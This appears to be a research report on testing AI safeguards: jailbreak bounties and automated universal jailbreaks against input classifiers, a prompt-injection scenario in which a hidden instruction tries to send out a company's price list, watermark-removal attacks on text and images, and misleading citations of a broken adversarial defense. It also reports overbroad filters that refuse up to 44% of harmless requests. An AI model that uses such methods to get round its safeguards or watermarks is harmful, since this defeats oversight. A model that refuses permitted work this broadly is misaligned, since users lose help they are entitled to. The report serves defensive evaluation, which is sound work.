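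No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak in either two-stage design during these tests. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty program did find some in the earlier design, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Both companies added mitigations. The testers had accounts exempt from bans, and they expect that a company would probably have closed an ordinary account after so many blocked attempts. They recommend watching for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a filter that judges each exchange separately may not be enough.

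### The arithmetic of false refusals

Suppose a service receives one million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, its filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests. If it also catches 95 of the harmful ones, about one blocked request in 106 is harmful. In general:

> share of blocks that are correct = (harmful requests × detection rate) ÷ (harmful requests × detection rate + harmless requests × false-positive rate)

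Catching all 100 harmful requests would improve this share only to one in 101. Lowering the false-positive rate matters far more, as the refusal rates from Anthropic's versions illustrate. The table uses each refusal rate as a false-positive rate and assumes that every version catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, though none of the tests established that detection rate.

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful share of blocks |
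|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | The 2025 prototype | 440,000 | 1 in 4,633 |
| 1.74% | The improved method with the broader rules | 17,400 | 1 in 184 |
| 1% | The example above | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.38% | The chemical-weapons version | 3,800 | 1 in 41 |
| 0.05% | The 2026 production version | 500 | 1 in 6 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, staff who reviewed every block would read more than 10,000 messages to find 95 bad ones, and if a company banned everyone it blocked, most of the customers it banned would be innocent. At 0.05%, review and investigation become realistic. A low false-positive rate therefore improves security as well as convenience, especially if the defense depends on noticing people who trigger the filter repeatedly.

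When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05% because it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. If each of 20 requests in a session had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, about 5% of sessions would be affected.

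### Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters too broad because the model was so capable in biology and hacking. When a filter triggers, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which the company calls a fallback. At launch, the filter blocked almost everything in biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes the first major correction. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

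The 85% drop in fallbacks is good evidence that the filter became less of a nuisance, but by itself it is no evidence about safety, since turning the filter off would eliminate fallbacks entirely. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but the post gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company improved the filter or accepted slightly more risk to reduce complaints, though retraining on more precise rules makes an improvement plausible.

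Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and obtained a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a newly trained cybersecurity classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure is evidence that the repair worked against one known technique, but it doesn't measure how the filter handles new ones.

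In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool that the cybersecurity filter would intervene about 60% less often per session with the next version. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. The filter can intervene less often under the new policy even if it is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those on its Opus 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current version keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and vetted organizations are offered a less restricted model.

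### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can test Claude's filters by attacking them or by counting how many harmless questions they refuse. But only Anthropic has the traffic needed to measure how often they refuse its actual users, and only Anthropic can measure how much computing power they use. Anthropic produced the 0.05%, 85% and 60% figures itself and has a commercial interest in each.

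Resistance to attack is easier for outsiders to test, but the public still gets much of the outside evidence from Anthropic. The company said in June 2026 that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that this testing included an external bounty program of more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong. UK AISI's account of its automated method is stronger outside evidence because the testers published it themselves and disclosed the help they had from exempt accounts.

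Outsiders and Anthropic also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced one shortly after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had a panel of three judge models recheck every apparent success. He concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This doesn't contradict the bounty results, because Franco tested a wide range of harms, while Anthropic's strictest filters cover a few areas and its testers were looking for a single method that works across a whole area.

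To settle such disputes, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with industry partners. It rates a cybersecurity jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The scores add up to one of five levels, from "informational" to "critical". A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that statement applies only to the top level and would be compatible with a "high" jailbreak.

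### Prompt injection: harden the model or limit the damage

A filter can screen for weapons questions by their subject matter, but a prompt injection may be a request as ordinary as forwarding a file. One defense is to make the model, or a separate detector, better at distinguishing instructions from data. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concerns instructions planted in material that Gemini models read, and cites earlier defenses of this type, including Spotlighting.

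The evidence for this approach is attack success rates. For example, one-third of attacks still beat Gemini 4 Argon at the largest query budget. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, its most robust model on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but the announcement gives no success rate. Such results may reflect real improvement, but they don't show that a particular action can't happen.

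*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which is designed to provide that kind of assurance. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's message and email the summary to a colleague, Dana, but the message contains a hidden instruction to send the company's price list to an outside address. A hardened model has to recognize the instruction and ignore it.

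Before any model reads the supplier's text, CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program that reads the message, summarizes it, and sends the summary to Dana. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also labels data by origin and checks those labels against a security policy before the program uses a tool. Ordinary code performs the check, so the wording of the hidden instruction doesn't affect it. Even if the model that writes the summary follows that instruction, it can't add a second email or change the address.

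This guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the agent reports. The supplier's message could give a false delivery date, and Dana's summary would repeat it. The guarantee also holds only if the policy is right and the software enforces it correctly. A policy that lets the agent send price lists to any supplier, for example, would still allow some thefts.

This protection makes an agent less useful, as Nasr and colleagues cautioned. An agent can't plan every step in advance if it has to read a document to find out what to do. If a user says "do whatever Dana's message asks," the message determines what the agent does, and the system must refuse, ask for approval or give up the protection. Companies also have to write the policies, and a strict policy can block legitimate work just as an overly sensitive filter does.

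*Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies a weakness in the language CaMeL uses for its plans, a restricted form of Python. Some features inherited from Python make programs hard to analyze before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. The paper proposes a new language built for security. An attacker might also look for gaps in CaMeL's policies.

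## Does a watermark that works in a study work on real AI output?

A watermark helps only if a detector can still find it later, unlike a filter, which can stop harm by itself. Researchers often report excellent detection rates from tests on unedited output. But an essay found online may be short, and people may have altered an essay or picture since the model produced it.

### Counting green tokens

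John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and a red list. The developer adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than chance would predict. A large δ makes the watermark more robust, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that it also makes the text worse.

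A detector with the key can rebuild the list at each position and count the green tokens. As *BiMark* (2025) explains, the share of green tokens in text without the watermark should be close to γ, because a human writer doesn't know which tokens are green. The count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. In T tokens it averages γT, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). If the detector finds g green tokens, the test statistic is:

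> z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the chance level.

Suppose a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones and γ is 0.5. An unmarked passage of that length would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. Now suppose someone replaces half of the tokens. About 65 of the 100 remaining tokens and 50 of the 100 new ones would be green, for an expected total of 115, and z would fall to 2.12. A detector set to a 1% false-positive rate flags only passages with a z of at least 2.33, so it would miss more than half of the passages edited this way.

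Scattered edits can do more damage. If each list depends on the token just before it, replacing one token also changes the list for the next. Replacing half of the tokens at random leaves only about a quarter of the positions with both their own token and the one before unchanged. The expected count is then 107.5, and z is about 1.06. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler version with a single fixed green list, which avoids this extra loss.

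A longer text can make up for editing, because z grows with the square root of the length if the share of green tokens stays the same. With a fixed list, an 800-token passage with half of its tokens replaced would score 4.24 again. An unedited passage of 50 tokens would score only 2.12.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, while Google's SynthID-Text can leave them unchanged on average and instead control the random choice among likely words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

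The system combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary in each round of the tournament. The system then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. In a three-round tournament, eight candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher first-round score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners compete on their second-round scores, and the last two on their third-round scores. The model outputs the final winner. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments.

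A detector with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should score about one half on average, and watermarked text should score higher.

The watermark needs words to choose between. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word a 50% chance. Half of the time, both candidates in a first-round pair are the same word, and the winner's score is 1 with a probability of 50%. The rest of the time they are different words, and the winner's score is 1 unless both words have a score of 0, so the probability is 75%. Overall, the winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases. If the model gives its options probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average first-round score of the winners is:

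> 1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …)

If the model gives one word a 99% chance and another 1%, the average is 50.5%, so the chosen word adds almost nothing to the signal. If only one word is possible, the average is exactly 50%. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct second word. Much computer code is similar, because a different symbol would break the program. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to give high probability to fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

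In the weather example, "overcast" still wins half the time on average across all possible keys. This holds when each match has two competitors. Google can also run matches with more competitors, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

### The test on 20 million responses

Google tested the two-competitor version on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favored the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

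Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare a small open model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

These are good tests of whether the watermark makes answers worse. They aren't evidence about removal, because users were rating answers, not trying to defeat a detector. Even the live test's large sample doesn't prove that the whole system works, because a thumbs-up rating doesn't show whether a detector would recognize the answer.

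### What strong detection figures assume

Studies that report strong detection usually use long passages with little or no editing. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing weakens the watermark, especially paraphrasing by another language model. They also describe how a detector can reach a 95% detection rate with 1% false positives by leaving uncertain passages unclassified. This is sensible, but the 95% applies only to the passages the detector classifies, so readers also need to know how many it leaves out.

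Detection also requires the right key. A company checking for its own watermark has the key in ordinary use, so a study of that case can realistically give it to the detector. A teacher with an essay of unknown origin would have to try every provider's detector, because each provider uses its own key and perhaps its own method. If ten detectors each had an independent 1% false-positive rate, at least one would wrongly flag an honest student's essay almost 10% of the time.

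Finally, a watermark works only if the provider adds it. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this is hard to enforce for open models, which people run on their own computers. A student can avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't add one.

### Can an attacker remove any watermark?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023; not the Zhang group that studied guard models) proved that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the output. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which watermarking method the provider used.

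The proof assumes that the attacker has two tools. A quality oracle judges whether a new response to the prompt is at least as good as the original. A perturbation oracle makes random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated changes must also be able to reach the full range of good responses fairly quickly, a property called mixing. Edits that only ever produced close variants of the original response wouldn't be enough.

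The attacker makes one random change after another, rejecting any that lower the text's quality. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting text or the key, so a detector with a low false-positive rate will almost always treat it as unmarked. The final text doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. A student who wants to cheat, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade.

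Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks, using the open model Llama 2 7B. For the green-list method, the average z-score fell from 6.24 to 1.63, just below the usual cut-off for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that average covers only the texts from which the attack removed the watermark.

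The theorem rules out what the paper calls a strong watermark, one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without a significant loss of quality. It leaves open how well a weak watermark can work, one that has to withstand only a stated set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues say that weak watermarks could still help developers keep AI text out of training data, or make cheating less convenient.

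The theorem also doesn't establish that real attackers have the two tools. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, using three text watermarks and seven ways of changing a text, from swapping single words to paraphrasing whole documents. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which response the altered text had come from. Stronger models handled the cases that weaker ones couldn't settle, and together they identified the right response every time. The altered texts were therefore still far from independent of their starting points.

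Judging quality was also difficult. The best automatic judge scored 77% on F1, a combined measure of accuracy, against human judgments. Over hundreds of edits, such errors can let a text deteriorate or block useful changes. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time. After human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse, the estimated success rate fell to about 10%.

That average includes attacks that hardly ever worked, but a real attacker would choose the best one available. After human review, the most successful attack on each watermark worked about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time. These estimates are rough, because reviewers read at most 20 successful cases for each combination of watermark and attack. The average success rate before human review rose from 26% to 36% if the attacker could see the detector's score and keep the version with the lowest one.

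The two papers are compatible. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin, so slow mixing doesn't prevent removal. The 10% figure comes from particular attacks that used the automatic judges of early 2025. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which is plausible for the assumption about judging quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that removal was harder in practice than the theorem suggests, but they didn't establish a lasting limit on what attackers can do.

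### Ten billion images and a test on 20

Images have more room for a watermark than text does. Google's SynthID-Image uses one neural network to add an invisible pattern to a finished picture and another to detect it, so it can work with any image generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames. This shows that the system can operate at that scale, but not how many of those pictures the detector would still recognize after people had posted, edited and reposted them.

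Gowal and colleagues distinguish robustness to everyday changes, such as compression and ordinary image effects, from security against people who try to remove or forge the watermark. They report that SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, is more robust than competing methods across a wide range of everyday changes, but the version in Google's own products may perform differently. They say that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

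In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (August 2026) tested watermark removal on Google's commercial system. They altered 20 images made with Imagen 3 and checked them with Gemini's verification feature. All 20 evaded detection. An older removal method failed on all 20 images, which suggests that the verification feature was working properly.

Twenty images are too few to estimate a removal rate for everything Google watermarks. The test also used a consumer feature, and Google may have more sensitive detectors. Still, the result shows that a skilled attacker can defeat the public check while keeping picture quality high. It doesn't contradict Gowal and colleagues, because they never claimed that removal was impossible. A newspaper checking a suspicious picture should therefore treat a detected watermark as useful evidence of AI generation, but not assume the picture is more likely to be real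 if none is found.

### The watermark in Claude

Text watermarks attracted much more public attention in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Anthropic compares to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows about the digits can check afterward whether the game used them.

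Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers and that readers can't see it. It also says the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and that nobody can use it to trace a text to a person, organization or chat.

The company acknowledges several limits. Detection doesn't work well on short passages, and factual text and code carry less of the watermark. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a full rewrite will. A positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, so even a perfect detector couldn't settle whether a student had cheated.

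Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models in early December 2026, including some that predate the announcement. Six of the older models may not reliably include the watermark if a developer changes certain settings for how the model chooses words. The detector was still in private preview, open to eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses.

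Many users reacted angrily to the announcement. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes complaints that the watermark would damage code and secretly identify users. Some users called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others called it inescapable. Within a week, a tool on the software-sharing site GitHub that claimed to remove the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars, which work like bookmarks. Nobody had published evidence that the tool worked, and its users couldn't check because Anthropic had not yet released a detector.

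### Evidence about the method and evidence about the product

Nemecek and colleagues argue that much of this dispute confuses evidence about a watermark family with evidence about a deployment. The family is the published method, which anyone can test on an open model. The deployment is the version a company runs, with its own settings, keys and detector. For example, Anthropic could apply the watermark more weakly than the published method does, or turn it off for very predictable text. A test of the open-source code wouldn't reveal either choice.

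They tested the family on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the version that doesn't change the model's average word probabilities. For each of 500 ordinary prompts, they compared a watermarked answer with an unmarked one that started from the same random seed. They also generated a second unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much two unmarked answers differ by chance.

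The watermark changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. A language model compared unlabeled pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked answers and rated most pairs as ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the watermarked answers won 50.1% of comparisons for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama.

The researchers also had both models solve 364 programming problems, ten times each. The table gives the results for prose and code, with detection rates measured at a 1% false-positive rate. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

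| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation for full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Programs passing their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs passing their tests, watermarked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Separation for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The results barely support the complaint that watermarking ruins code. The watermark had no measurable effect on Gemma's programs and lowered Llama's success rate by 3.1 percentage points. That drop is small but probably real, since changing the seed didn't cause a similar drop.

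Detection was the bigger problem. At 200 tokens, the detector missed 61% of unedited watermarked prose. For code, it did barely better than guessing. Most programs were short, and 25% to 31% were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have distinguished those.

These figures may understate what a company can achieve. Nemecek and colleagues averaged the raw scores, but Google's open-source release also includes a trained detector, and a company could choose a stronger watermark. A stronger watermark might affect quality more, though, so Anthropic can't assume that one version would match both the best quality result and the best detection result from different versions.

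Outsiders have checked one of Anthropic's assurances directly by inspecting Claude's text for hidden characters and counting its tokens, and both results are consistent with the company's account. They would need matching answers with and without the watermark to test the quality claim on Claude itself, but Anthropic hasn't released these.

The privacy claim is harder to check. The published method doesn't put a user's identity into the text. But if a company gave each customer a different key, it could identify the customer by finding which key matched. Outsiders testing the text couldn't tell whether customers had separate keys or shared one. Nemecek and colleagues have no evidence that Anthropic uses separate keys, but they conclude that only an independent audit of the keys could establish whether it does.

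### Looking for Claude's watermark without the key

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect the watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 from its answers alone. In a published test for this, researchers prompt a model to repeat a sentence ending in a certain run of digits and then add one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A watermark makes the model's choice of word depend partly on the preceding tokens, so the same digits should favor the same word even if the rest of the sentence changes.

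The test worked on a small open model with SynthID-Text. It found no watermark in Fable's output in any of the first ten configurations, although Anthropic said the model had one.

One possible explanation involves a feature that stops SynthID-Text from adding the watermark twice after the same short sequence of tokens. The open-source code looks for repeats only in the model's answer. Desyatirikov changed it to check the prompt too. The test could then no longer find the watermark, because the model was copying the digits from the prompt, though the watermark remained active elsewhere. The experiment shows how the test can fail, but not whether Claude works this way.

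Desyatirikov then designed a test in which the model had to write 40 space-separated digits as one number. On Fable, the average share of answers containing the word it used most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The variation was 7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic listed as watermarked at the time.

This looked like a successful detection, and the main statistical test supported it. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some digits more often than others, which could have created a false pattern. Desyatirikov's plan did not allow a positive finding under those conditions, so the official result was inconclusive. An open model with no watermark later varied by 59 points on the same kind of test, which made the Fable result less convincing.

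By November, Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to its list of watermarked models. In a test that month on the same prompts as before, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern close to Fable's and with no refusals. This is stronger evidence because it compares the same model before and after the reported change, though Anthropic could have changed something else in the meantime. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect, and changed word-choice settings don't explain that because the test used the defaults.

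Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for the pattern in Fable's answers, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm this. Someone who stopped after the first ten tests might have concluded that Fable had no watermark, even though the same test had worked well on an open model.

### Measuring how much AI text there is

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, propose using watermarks to estimate how much AI-generated content a website, school or publisher receives, instead of judging whether individual items are AI-generated. They compare this to testing wastewater, which can show how widely a disease has spread in a town without identifying who is ill. A university that found a large increase in AI-written essays might change its assignments without accusing any student.

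An invented example shows why a weak detector can still be useful for this. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts of about 200 tokens each, and 20,000 of them contain a watermark. A detector that catches 39% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 7,800 of the first group and 800 of the second. It will miss 12,200 watermarked posts, so it would be a poor way to judge individual writers. But the website can estimate the total from the share of posts flagged:

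> watermarked share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the flagged share is 8.6%, so the estimate is (0.086 − 0.01) ÷ (0.39 − 0.01), or 20%, which is correct.

The calculation depends on knowing the detection rate for the posts people actually submit. If users edit their posts enough to reduce the detection rate from 39% to 20%, the detector will flag only 4.8% of all posts. A website that still assumes 39% will estimate that 10% are watermarked, half the true figure. Susser and colleagues suggest that watermarks need less outside calibration than wastewater tests, because the same system adds and detects the signal. This argument is good when the text comes straight from the model, but a website would still have to measure the effect of editing, because an apparent fall in AI writing could mean that people had begun to edit it more.

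The estimate also leaves out text from models without a watermark and from any provider whose detector the website can't use. Forged watermarks could make the estimate too high. In most current systems, anyone with the detector's key can also produce text with the same watermark, so sharing keys widely would make forgery easier.

Susser and colleagues worry that policymakers might treat this kind of monitoring as a solution and forget that they still have to decide what to do about the results. But the researchers expect people to have less reason to remove a watermark if nobody uses it to block or punish them. A university that wants a reliable estimate may therefore do better to promise students that it won't use the detector in individual cheating cases.

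## How does a qualified finding come to be cited as a working defense?

Few people who choose a safeguard read the paper that first tested it. They rely on surveys, product guides, security catalogs and regulations, whose writers may have relied on other summaries. Any of these writers can leave out a condition on the original result, or the fact that someone later broke the defense. Defensive distillation is a good case to follow because Carlini and Wagner broke it early and completely.

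### Defensive distillation after its break

Papernot and colleagues' 2015 results for defensive distillation came from a static test, and Carlini and Wagner had broken the defense by August 2016. Anyone who has written about distillation since then could have reported both facts.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original figure, a fall in attack success from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. It attributes this "remarkable improvement" to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. But Carlini and Wagner had shown nine years earlier that those tiny gradients made the original test misleading.

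A new test can also repeat the old mistake of using only standard attacks, which can't show how a defense would do against an attacker who responds to it. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) trained a distilled model on 100 samples and tested it on images altered by several standard attacks. It reports that the defense succeeded 71% of the time overall but only 46% of the time against an attack called DeepFool, and it calls the defense effective.

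Other researchers applied distillation in new fields. *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) uses it on models that estimate how a radio signal changes on its way to a receiver. The paper concludes that the method "works pretty well against all types of adversarial attacks", but the experiment covered only a few types. One was Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes the result stronger than one based only on older attacks. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation on image classifiers, which doesn't prove that it fails on radio signals. But a defense can have a different weak point in a new task, and a tester would have to look for it there.

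*Attention-Enhanced Defensive Distillation Network for Channel Estimation in V2X mm-Wave Secure Communication*, a paper about radio links between vehicles and their surroundings, credits defensive distillation to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, but they proposed ordinary distillation, a way to compress a large model into a smaller one. A reader who follows the reference will find a paper about compression that describes no attacks and gives no reason to check whether the defense was later broken.

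*A Comprehensive Review* also describes defensive distillation as training a smaller network to imitate a larger one, although Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size. The journal article *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* similarly says that the distilled model imitates a more complex one. These shared errors suggest that some writers worked from summaries that had already confused defensive distillation with ordinary distillation. The journal article also calls defensive distillation "a powerful tool" for high-stakes uses such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, but the original experiments used handwritten digits and small color photographs.

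Reports that defensive distillation had been broken were easy to find, and a citation that mentions the break is hardly any longer. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives the original figures for both image datasets, then reports that other researchers rebuilt the models and beat them with an attack that needed no access to their internals. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) credits ordinary distillation to Hinton and the defense to Papernot, and adds Carlini and Wagner's successful attack in a single sentence. An open textbook hosted by eCampusOntario lists three kinds of defense that have proved resilient, and distillation isn't among them. The three are adversarial training, formal verification, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

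### From papers to catalogs and products

Many security teams don't read surveys of this kind and work from catalogs instead. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. MITRE added an entry on hardening models in April 2023. An older version of the entry, preserved in a threat-sharing database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, recommends techniques "such as adversarial training or network distillation".

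MITRE revised the entry on July 31, 2026. The new version lists adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation and certified robustness. It replaced a vague term with the exact name, defensive distillation, ten years after that defense was broken. It includes no warning and no references.

MITRE was more careful in other entries it revised the same day. In the one on cleaning up a model's inputs, it tells users to test their method against adversaries who take it into account. In another, it warns that limiting the number of queries may not stop attacks that need only a few. MITRE's staff clearly know about adaptive attacks, and they wrote in the hardening entry only that techniques "may include" distillation, which is weaker than claiming that distillation works. Still, they listed distillation, a broken defense, with adversarial training and certified robustness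 as though the three had similar support.

CIRCL's copy links the entry to attack techniques that it "mitigates" and tags the links "almost-certain". The tag probably records confidence that MITRE lists the connection, rather than the chance that the defense will work. A company that loads the database into its own software may see only the tag.

Mindgard, an AI security company that sells tests of AI systems, recommends "adversarial training or network distillation" in *Model Hardening*, a page of its product guide. The wording is so close to MITRE's older entry that it probably came from there. The page also lists gradient masking as a technique that makes models more robust, although researchers use that term for the effect that made distillation look stronger than it was in its original test. The CAPTCHA survey also treats gradient masking as a defense, but adds that it works only against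 attacks that use gradients.

Tutorials can spread a technique without overselling it. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a guide to a software library, includes distillation among the defenses it teaches but calls adversarial training the "gold standard". Students may well learn something from building a weak defense, but its inclusion in a tutorial is not a reason to deploy it.

These cases show how a broken defense can keep its reputation, but not how often that happens. Estimating a rate would require collecting every paper that cites distillation and classifying how each one describes it. The neurologist Steven Greenberg did this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) for the claim that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis.

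Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations between them. Writers tended to cite the studies that supported the claim and neglect those that weakened it. Papers with no data of their own spread the claim further, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. The history of distillation contains similar steps, such as the journal article that recommends distillation for medical diagnosis. But a few chosen examples can't show whether such papers outnumber the careful ones.

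### Watermarks in American policy

Watermarking reached government policy while researchers were still learning how easily people could remove it. In July 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, to tell users when content was AI-generated. This promise was about future work, so it didn't misstate any existing result, but it assumed that robust mechanisms were achievable.

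President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to study ways of labeling synthetic content. It defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove", and the definition covered text as well as pictures, sound and video. The order thus made difficulty of removal part of the definition, although it has to be established by testing each watermark against each kind of editing. Within weeks, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues published a proof that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering quality. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

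### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. The law sets four criteria for the marking, which must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable. Companies have to meet them only to the extent that current technology allows, given the cost and the kind of content. According to the European Commission, the duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and systems on the market by then had until December 2 to comply.

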